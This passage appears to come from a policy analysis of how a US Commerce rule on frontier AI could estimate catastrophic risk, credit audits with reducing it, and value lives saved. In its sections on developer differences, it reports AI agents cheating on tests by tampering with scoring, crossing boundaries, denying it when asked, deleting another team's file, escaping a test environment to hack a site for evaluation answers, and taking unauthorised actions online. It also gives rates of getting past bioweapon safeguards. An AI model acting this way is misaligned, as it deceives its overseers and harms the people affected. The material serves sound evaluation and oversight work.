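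*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the procedure, using both human experts and language models as estimators. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the modellers admit that their main limitation is probably that they rely on just two cybersecurity benchmarks. Some of their experts thought the benchmark task had little to do with the attack step they had to estimate. One critic in that discussion would rather ask experts directly whether a particular attacker could carry out a particular technique with the model in question. That would avoid the doubtful inference from benchmark task to attack step, but would make the answer harder for an outsider to check.

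### Surveys of researchers

The most cited survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which covered 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

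Commerce could make little use of the 5 percent figure. The survey question set no deadline, so nobody can convert the answer into a yearly probability. It also combined extinction with a loss of control that might kill nobody, and an agency would value those outcomes very differently. The survey also asked about the subject in several other ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of consequences as serious as extinction.

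Results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard an adapted version of the question, and the median answer was around 50 percent. People who attend a talk about AI and extinction are not a random sample. The 2023 survey could have a milder form of the same bias, because only about 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part.

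Kauk put the original question to 241 AI models in November 2026 and got a median answer of 10 percent, with much closer agreement than among researchers. This adds very little evidence because, as Kauk concludes, the models' position is unlikely to be an independent judgement. Eighteen percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three more alarming estimates that individual researchers have made this year. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Commerce could not average these estimates because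 they cover different periods and assume different policies, but they show that some people with inside knowledge of frontier models are far more worried than the median survey respondent.

### Forecasting tournaments and panels

Forecasting tournaments fix several of these problems by giving each question a date and a definition. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. The debates did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The experts thought an AI event that killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 35 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

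The newer estimates come from LEAP and the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). AIRO, which the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in September in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), reports the median forecast of four leading AI models.

| Who made the forecast | When | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
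| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's four AI models | September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

*Probability of an AI-caused event that kills more than a tenth of humanity (at least a tenth for AIRO).*

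The 2022 and 2026 panels consisted of different experts, so the fall from 5 to 2 percent for 2050 may not mean that experts have become less worried. Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether opinion is changing, and the institute designed LEAP to do this for three years.

AIRO's best argument is that AI models forecast accurately on other subjects. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) also reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but adds that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less conventional ones. The probability of an unprecedented disaster is a less conventional question. The four models also disagreed, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. All four come from OpenAI or Anthropic, which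 the Commerce rule would regulate, so commenters could easily object to relying on them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a third recent source, uses the Delphi method, which the Circular mentions. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years. The study counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it involved more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The average estimates were 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0 percent for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

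These figures are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. The LEAP experts gave a one-in-four chance that a major event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Combined with their 62 percent, that implies about a 16 percent chance of an event with only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a much deadlier event over a slightly shorter period. This may be partly because Saeri and colleagues reported means instead of medians, and because their definition also included severe damage to democracy or privacy. Commerce would have to separate out the deaths and property damage before using the results.

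It also could not add the 24 risks together. Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated and that nobody estimated the chance that at least one would occur. They add that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below 10 percent. The study's confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, shows only how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not how far that average might be from the true probability.

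### Turning a century's risk into a yearly one

Many estimates cover decades or a century, whereas a regulatory impact analysis uses annual figures. If the risk is constant, a total probability *P* over *n* equal periods gives a probability for each period of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). A risk of 17 percent per century, close to the one-in-six figure that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in 2020 for all existential risks combined, is therefore about 1.85 percent per decade (1 − 0.83^0.1) and about 0.19 percent per year. Dividing 17 percent by ten gives 1.7 percent, which is slightly too low because humanity faces the later decades' risk only if it survives the earlier ones.

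AI is changing too fast for its risk to plausibly stay constant. In November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, the models of 2029 could be far more dangerous than today's, and developers would have had little time to test safeguards for them.

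LEAP's forecasters expect slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. These dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated its speed, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it more. Even LEAP's dates fall within the first few years of a rule's life, so they do not justify assuming constant risk.

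The timing of the risk can change the estimated benefits by a factor of several. If half of the century's cumulative risk falls in the first decade, the same 17 percent total implies an 8.9 percent risk for that decade, compared with 1.85 percent if the risk is constant. A ten-year analysis that assumed constant risk would then understate the risk by a factor of almost five. It would overstate the risk if dangerous capabilities arrived later than expected.

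Forecasts with several end dates let an analyst estimate how annual risk changes over time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) did this with tournament forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity. The biosecurity experts' forecasts implied a risk of 0.18 percent a year before 2030, 0.35 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.05 percent a year from then on. Only 14 experts contributed, so the exact path means little. AIRO's forecasts also imply a risk that rises and then falls, with 0.01 percent for the first twelve months, about 0.14 percent a year from then until the end of 2030, 0.29 percent a year until 2050, and 0.14 percent a year from then on.

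Commerce could also estimate the risk separately for different speeds of AI progress. LEAP's experts thought an event that killed a tenth of humanity by 2030 was about twelve times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Weighting the scenarios equally gives a probability of 0.54 percent, nearly twice the experts' unconditional estimate of 0.3 percent. This approach would let Commerce update the weights each year based on what AI models can do, without changing the rest of the analysis.

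### Whether the estimates are good enough to use

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number when faced with a complicated set of considerations. Good evidence supports that scepticism. When researchers asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5 percent with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. The two forms differed in whether they asked for percentages or odds and in the examples they gave. Even professionals can make mistakes with wording, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* drew a correction over how the institute had framed and reported one of the panel's questions.

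Careful discussion doesn't necessarily remove the gaps between groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. The ordinary average is about 10 percent, but averaging the odds geometrically, another standard method, gives 1.7 percent. Commerce could therefore change its estimate about sixfold just by changing how it averages the forecasts.

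No one can check these forecasts in time, either. Ten years without a disaster would be very weak evidence for an annual probability of 0.1 percent over one of 1 percent, because such a decade is likely under both. Forecasters' records on other questions help a little, but accuracy about elections or benchmark scores is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction.

An agency that refuses to state a probability still acts on an implicit one. If Commerce issues a rule that costs $300 million a year, it implicitly values the reduction in risk at $300 million or more, and if OIRA blocks the rule because nobody can quantify the risk, it implicitly values the reduction at less. The adequacy test in the House of Representatives bill would also require a judgment about the size of the risk, because a verifier would have to weigh a model's benefits against it.

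It would be better to publish the probabilities as a wide range, because the evidence on the largest events is too unstable to support a single best estimate. The evidence does rule out treating the risk as zero or negligible, since no panel gave a probability of zero and even a 0.3 percent risk by 2030 would be intolerable in most regulated industries. The evidence on an AI-assisted epidemic is somewhat better. A range of about 0.5 to 2 percentage points of added risk per year would be defensible if Commerce showed that current models have the assumed capabilities.

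The range should reflect both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounts for roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts. A distribution built only from the experts' central estimates would therefore leave out about half of the variation.

### How federal rules on evidence would treat the estimates

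The 2003 Circular allows expert judgement but gives little help in deciding when it is good enough. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls OMB's guidance vague for cases where analysts cannot quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence. In 2006, OMB proposed a bulletin on risk assessment that would have required agencies to give a range of plausible estimates whenever they quantified a risk. The National Academies agreed that a single estimate can mislead, but questioned what OMB meant by words such as "central" and "plausible". The meaning of "central" matters in practice for AI because the mean in the 2023 survey was three times the median.

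OMB's 2002 information-quality guidelines also apply. They require "influential" information to be transparent enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce the results. If secrecy prevents that, as it might with details of biological weapons, the agency must carry out especially rigorous checks of its own. Independently peer-reviewed work is generally presumed to be objective, though a challenger can rebut the presumption.

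OMB's 2004 peer-review bulletin exempts regulatory impact analyses that OIRA reviews, but not the underlying data and models. Commerce would therefore need peer review for a new model of AI risk. The strictest procedures apply to scientific assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that are novel or controversial. A federal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe would be both novel and controversial.

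| Evidence | How it would probably fare |
|---|---|
| Incident records | Easy to document and check, but useful only for the rate of smaller harms |
| Extrapolation from small events | Easy to reproduce; reviewers would demand evidence for the shape of the curve |
| Chains of steps | Acceptable as a structure; one author's probabilities would carry little weight |
| Models of particular attacks | Closest to the simulation models the Circular accepts; the inputs would need peer review |
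| Surveys of researchers | Acceptable as evidence of opinion; weak as probabilities because of low response and missing dates |
| Forecasting panels and Delphi studies | Within the Circular's allowance for expert judgement, if the agency explains how it chose and combined the experts |
| Forecasts by AI models | No established practice; reproducibility and conflicts of interest would both be problems |

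Agencies have used expert judgement in major rules before. For its 2006 standards on fine-particle pollution, EPA asked twelve experts for probability distributions of the pollution's effect on death rates, and reported the results in its regulatory impact analysis. EPA (2013) prepared a white paper on when and how to use such methods. But those experts could draw on large studies of people who had breathed polluted air, so the precedent supports the method more than it supports any particular estimate for AI.

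A more recent order, President Trump's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* of May 2025, could make OIRA less receptive. It directs agencies to rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the decision. Commerce could answer that such scenarios are pertinent because Congress ordered it to address catastrophic risk. That argument is stronger for events near the bill's threshold, which LEAP's experts consider more likely than not by 2050, than it is for extinction.

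Commerce would have little time to gather better evidence. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency may need OIRA's approval to ask ten or more people outside the government the same questions, and getting that approval requires public notices of 60 and 30 days. Those notices alone would take half of the 180 days the bill allows. Commerce would probably have to adapt published forecasts for its first rule and commission its own panel in time for the first revision.

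## How much of the risk a US rule would remove

The benefit of a rule is the reduction in risk, which is the probability of a catastrophe without the rule minus the probability with it over the same period. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 percent without the rule and 0.9 percent with it, the risk reduction is 0.1 percentage points. The remaining 0.9 percent does not count toward the rule's benefits, even if it is alarming.

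A rule can lower the risk only at the developers it covers. To do so, it has to change what those developers do, the change has to make dangerous failures rarer, and rarer failures have to lead to fewer catastrophes. The table multiplies invented numbers for these steps.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that comes from developers the rule covers | 40% | 60% | 80% |
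| Share of that risk at developers that improve because of the rule | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Fall in dangerous failures at those developers | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Fall in catastrophes for each 1% fall in failures | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Share of the total risk removed | 0.3% | 4.5% | 22.4% |

None of the central figures is especially pessimistic, but together they imply that the rule would remove less than a twentieth of the risk. If the baseline risk of a $100 billion disaster is 1 percent a year, the rule would reduce it by 0.045 percentage points, which is worth $45 million a year. The high estimate is about 75 times the low one. A simulation would give a narrower range, because the true values are unlikely to be all low or all high, but Commerce would still need evidence for each row.

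### Whether audits change what companies do

A federal rule would change developers' conduct mainly by requiring independent verification, since state laws and voluntary promises already cover most of the other duties. Nobody has run a licensed verification scheme for frontier AI long enough to measure its effect, so the evidence has to come from other industries.

Some of the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires heavily polluting plants to hire private environmental auditors. The plants chose and paid these auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors reported 7 percent of plants as exceeding the limit on airborne particles, when 59 percent actually did. For a randomly selected group of plants, the experimenters assigned the auditors, paid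 them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The FRONTIER Act looks more like Gujarat's original system than the reformed one, because developers would choose and pay both their auditors and their verifiers. The House bill does forbid a developer to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Commerce could go further without new legislation, because it would write the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the rechecks in Gujarat.

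Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest. After Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those whose governments blocked inspections. Those it could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. Commerce's licensing scheme would therefore probably work better if the department kept checking verifiers' work after licensing them.

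Nuclear operators and offshore oil companies in Britain have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough to operate. The method can fail when people treat it as paperwork. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

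Aviation and nuclear power have both become much safer over the decades, but it is hard to say how much audits contributed. Airlines that pass the industry's main safety audit have fewer accidents than others, but careful airlines are also more likely to seek the audit. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactors got new federal rules, an industry inspection body, better equipment and more experienced operators at around the same time.

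A randomised study of ordinary workplaces gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared California workplaces picked at random for inspection with similar workplaces that were not picked. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4 percent. This lies between the falls implied by the table's conduct and failures rows together, which are 3 percent in the low case and 15 percent in the central case.

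EPA has faced the same difficulty in regulating chemical plants that Commerce would face. In 2017 it issued a rule that included independent audits for plants that had had an accident. EPA estimated that the rule would cost about $130 million a year and that accidents caused about $275 million a year in damage, but it could not estimate how many accidents the rule would prevent. It repealed the audit requirement in 2019, before plants had to comply, so it never learned how many accidents the audits would have prevented.

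Developers' conduct also depends on what happens after a verifier reports weaknesses. Under the House bill, the verifier recommends corrective actions, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then judges whether that is enough. A developer that fails to reply or misleads the government faces a penalty, but the bill sets no penalty for leaving a weakness in place. It requires Commerce to decide in the licensing regulations when corrective action becomes mandatory. If Commerce wrote a weak provision, developers could publish their verifiers' criticisms and carry on without fixing the weaknesses, at least until the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order.

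The verifiers would have mixed incentives too. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct, so fear of lawsuits would do little to make it careful. But it could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and the verifier had not pointed out the problem. A verifier might ask too much of a client to protect its licence, or too little to keep the client.

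### How much developers differ

An AI rule may reduce risk by more than workplace inspections do, because a developer can correct a fault in every copy of a model it hosts and the weakest models have a lot of room to improve. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table combines rates from Gray Swan with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

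| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

If a rule reduced Grok 4.7's cheating rate to that of Gemini 4 Neon, the rate would fall by 84 percent, far more than the 9.4 percent fall in workplace injuries. But the rates for Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so a verifier that approved a company's general procedures could miss large differences between its products. Gemini 3.8 is from the older generation, and some of the improvement since then happened without a federal rule. The baseline should include any further improvement that would happen anyway.

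Commerce would need to be cautious about using these rates to measure catastrophic risk. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, which is far less serious than helping to build a weapon.

Rankings also depend on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 11.4 to 14.1 percent for three OpenAI models and 7.8 and 9.1 percent for two from Anthropic. OpenAI therefore did worse than Anthropic on AISI's test but better on Gray Swan's. AISI tested older models on offensive cybersecurity tasks, which may explain the reversal. Some of the gaps could also be due to chance. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of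 475 runs, or 14.1 percent, and with samples of that size chance could easily explain the difference between that rate and 11.4 percent.

How researchers count cheating can matter even more than which test they use. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. When the models had no instruction against cheating, 37.1 percent of their successful attempts involved it. An earlier audit by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. The denominators differ, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

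Kouremetis also tested a simple safeguard, telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent overall but increased it in four models. The models that still cheated searched the web less and probed the test's infrastructure more. A rule could have a similar effect if developers trained their models to pass a known test. Scores would improve, but some of the dangerous behaviour would move to areas the test didn't cover.

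The two developers with the lowest cheating rates have also had some of the most serious known incidents. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. Newer models may behave better. Good behaviour on everyday tasks may also be a poor guide to what agents do with powerful hacking tools.

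There is still a case for measuring small failures. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that a model with bad habits will keep them when more is at stake. Anthropic's August research gives this some support, since models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses dangers closer to a catastrophe, such as cyber offence, manipulation, strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Cheating rates would be most useful to Commerce as a warning sign alongside tests like these.

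### From fewer failures to fewer catastrophes

A lower failure rate doesn't reduce catastrophes in proportion if an attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, which is 2.9 percent of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them against Astra will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. That is only about 5 percentage points lower than the 99.8 percent for Neon, even though Astra's single-attempt rate is less than half of Neon's.

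Suppose instead that the developer notices the attacker and closes the account after five attempts. The chance of success is then about 14 percent against Astra and 27 percent against Neon, so the better safeguard prevents about half of the successes. Its value therefore depends on whether the developer also monitors accounts, which a verifier that examined only the model would miss.

An attacker still needs materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the pathogen, and other defences can stop the attack at each of these points. The experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* thought that safeguards on the models, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, could bring the yearly risk of an epidemic back from 1.5 percent to about 0.4 percent. That is a large reduction, but Commerce could not credit the rule with all of it, because the FRONTIER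 Act doesn't require DNA screening and would let developers publish their models' weights, after which anyone could remove the safeguards.

### What a domestic rule would miss

The House of Representatives bill covers companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". On paper, that includes foreign developers that sell to Americans, and an American company could escape only by giving up the American market as well as moving its data centres abroad. Few developers could afford that, so relocation is probably one of the smaller problems.

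Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a larger gap in what a US rule could cover. The best of them are mostly Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai were among the worst in Gray Swan's test. A start-up like Moonshot would probably fall below the revenue and spending thresholds for independent verification. Even if it met them, American officials would struggle to inspect its offices in Beijing.

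For any one dangerous capability, the rule may therefore only delay the added risk. Suppose a new capability adds 1 percentage point a year to the risk of an epidemic, and safeguards at covered developers would remove 30 percent of that increase. Over five years they would prevent 1.5 percentage points of risk. But if an open-weight model with the same capability appears after eight months, an attacker can switch to it, and the safeguards prevent only 0.2 points. The delay has some further value if governments use it to stockpile vaccines or software companies use it to fix their products.

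Open-weight models matter less for the risk that developers lose control of their own systems than for misuse. Loss of control may first occur with the most capable models, perhaps before their release, and the bill covers internal use. Commerce should therefore estimate the share of risk the rule covers separately for misuse and loss of control. The share is probably higher for loss of control, but there is also less evidence on how safeguards affect that risk.

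Coverage could shrink over time. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Developers could then build it without triggering the bill's duties, and the Under Secretary can raise the threshold but not lower it. A developer can also train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Emergency orders under the bill would cover models made this way, but its routine duties would not apply to those below the threshold.

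### How the rule could change risk abroad

A US rule might reduce risk in other countries. Foreign developers that want American customers might adopt the same safeguards everywhere, and other governments could copy the licensing scheme. A US rule could also make an international agreement easier. In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986, and countries agreed the Montreal Protocol a year later. The American ban was at most one cause among several, since new evidence about the ozone layer and the prospect of substitutes also mattered.

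A US rule could also slow careful developers and let less careful ones overtake them. Suppose that American developers have an 80 percent chance of being first to build a very powerful system, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if they are first and 30 percent if a less careful foreign rival is. The total risk is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 percent. Now suppose that the rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe if American developers are first to 8 percent, but also reduces their chance of being first to 70 percent. The total risk rises to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 30 = 14.6 percent. In this example, the rule reduces the total risk only if it lowers American developers' chance of being first by less than about seven percentage points.

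Rivals may also respond by taking more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) modelled teams that gain speed by skipping precautions. The danger was greatest when skill had little effect on who won, because skipping precautions then made the most difference. A developer with a long lead can take precautions without losing it, but a lead of only weeks may not be enough.

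The House bill as written would probably delay developers only a little. It requires no approval before release, developers may publish the transparency report on launch day, and verifiers can work while a model is in use. The delay would be longer if Commerce required developers to finish corrective actions before releasing a model. That requirement would make the rule more effective in the United States but also increase the chance of the country losing its lead, so Commerce would have to estimate both effects together.

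Some risks could increase within the covered companies too. Verifiers' access to records and systems would give spies more people to target. Safety researchers might spend time on compliance that they would otherwise spend finding faults. Customers and officials might become less careful once a verifier had approved a company. The 2003 Circular calls such harms countervailing risks and tells agencies to include the important ones in their analysis.

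In the central case of the first table, 40 percent of the risk comes from developers outside the rule. If the rule raised that risk by 11 percent, it would lose almost all of its benefit. The available evidence doesn't rule out an increase that large, but it doesn't suggest that one is likely for a rule that causes so little delay. Commerce should therefore present a net increase in risk as one of its scenarios and explain which provisions would make it more likely.

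### Why attribution is harder than estimating the total

Forecasters can estimate the total risk from AI without knowing which safeguards matter, but Circular A-4 requires an estimate of how much a rule would change that risk from the baseline. To make that estimate, they have to compare two futures that are alike except for one set of Commerce regulations, which no published panel has tried to do for the FRONTIER Act.

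Commerce should ask by what share the rule would cut the risk, then apply that share to its baseline estimate. If it asked separately for the risk with and without the rule, someone who thinks the baseline is about 1 percent would probably round both answers to 1, even if they believed the rule would reduce the risk to 0.955 percent. Even when Commerce asks for the share, with a baseline risk of 0.5 to 2 percent and the low and high shares from the first table, the reduction could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.45 percentage points a year, a 300-fold range.

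When comparing stricter and milder alternatives, Commerce might have to defend an estimate that quarterly verification removes 5 percent of the risk and six-monthly verification removes 4.5 percent, when it can barely defend either number. The reduction credited to each safeguard also depends on which others the analyst assumes are already in place. In the biological weapons example, moving from Neon's break rate to Astra's lowers an attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points if the attacker has 100 attempts, but by 14 points if the developer closes the account after five attempts.

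Commerce therefore could not justify a precise figure for the rule's effect. It could set out each step in the estimate, with a range and the supporting evidence. OIRA could then at least see which assumption matters most, and Commerce would know what to measure first.

### Measuring the effect after adoption

Dudley (2023), who ran OIRA from 2007 to 2009, urged OMB to give agencies more guidance on designing rules whose results they can learn from. An AI rule needs such a design more than most rules do, because its first analysis would rest on so little data.

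Commerce would have to start collecting data before the main duties apply. The House bill requires an incident-reporting system within 180 days of enactment, while the duty to have a safety framework starts after a year. That leaves about six months of reports for comparison. Verification would start later, leaving more time to record how developers behave without it.

The bill allows the Under Secretary to require additional information in each report, which Commerce could use to adjust incident counts for heavier use and closer scrutiny. It could ask how the developer found the problem, how heavily people were using the model, and which safeguard finally stopped the failure.

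Serious incidents may also be too rare for Commerce to detect a modest improvement. If developers reported 20 a year and the rule cut that to 14, Commerce would need about four years of data before the rule and another four after it to be reasonably confident that the fall was not chance. Recording less serious events would produce results sooner. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived people. Twenty-five cases involved both overstepping and deception. Commerce could use a similar scale for near misses.

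Commerce could also run the same private set of tests on models the rule covers and models it does not, before and after each duty takes effect. If the failure rate fell from 12 to 5 percent in covered models and from 30 to 26 percent in others, a first estimate of the rule's effect would be 3 percentage points, the difference between the two declines. The estimate would be too low if uncovered developers copied the safeguards, and too high if covered developers trained for the tests. Commerce would need to keep replacing questions but retain enough old ones to compare results across years.

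A staged introduction would give stronger evidence. Commerce could choose by lottery which models get an extra assessment each quarter, then compare their later failure rates with those of the other models. It could also phase in the more expensive framework requirements on different dates for different groups of models. A lottery among companies would reveal little because there are only a few very large developers, but each one releases several models a year. Commerce should not delay a safeguard against an imminent danger for the sake of an experiment. For requirements whose value is uncertain, though, a delay of a few months would often do less harm than years of not knowing whether they work.

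Independent researchers would need access to the results, but the bill exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, and from January 2028 the Under Secretary's yearly reports to Congress would contain only anonymised totals of incidents. Commerce already has a model for sharing sensitive records safely in its Census Bureau, which lets approved researchers analyse confidential business data in secure facilities and checks their results before release.

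## Putting a money value on mass death and extinction

After Commerce estimates how much its rule would lower the risk, it has to put a dollar value on that reduction. For most health and safety rules, agencies routinely multiply the expected number of deaths avoided by a standard figure, the value of a statistical life (VSL). This method works better for very large disasters than one might expect from its enormous totals, but it omits some of the worst outcomes.

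### How agencies value a life

EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the VSL with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The VSL is therefore $10 million, the average payment divided by the cut in risk ($100 ÷ 0.00001). EPA stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

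Most estimates come from wages. If a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more than a similar but safer job, the implied VSL is again $10 million. Other studies ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) draws on 26 estimates from studies published between 1974 and 1991, 21 of them based on labour-market data. The 26 estimates range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million, and EPA's central figure is $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, or nearly $12 million at 2025 prices. EPA acknowledges that the studies are old and may reflect outdated attitudes to risk.

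Other departments use higher figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. For the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a central figure of $14.1 million for deaths in 2026, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million.

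Commerce seldom writes rules whose main purpose is to save lives, so it would probably borrow one of these figures. A special, higher figure for AI would risk litigation and the appearance of inflating benefits. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) cited both concerns when it withdrew its own VSL guidance in February 2026, less than two years after issuing it, and returned to a method consistent with other agencies'.

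### From fifty deaths to a whole population

The table multiplies the three HHS figures by the number of deaths in disasters of different sizes. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.

| Deaths | Low VSL | Central VSL | High VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $330 million | $705 million | $1.1 billion |
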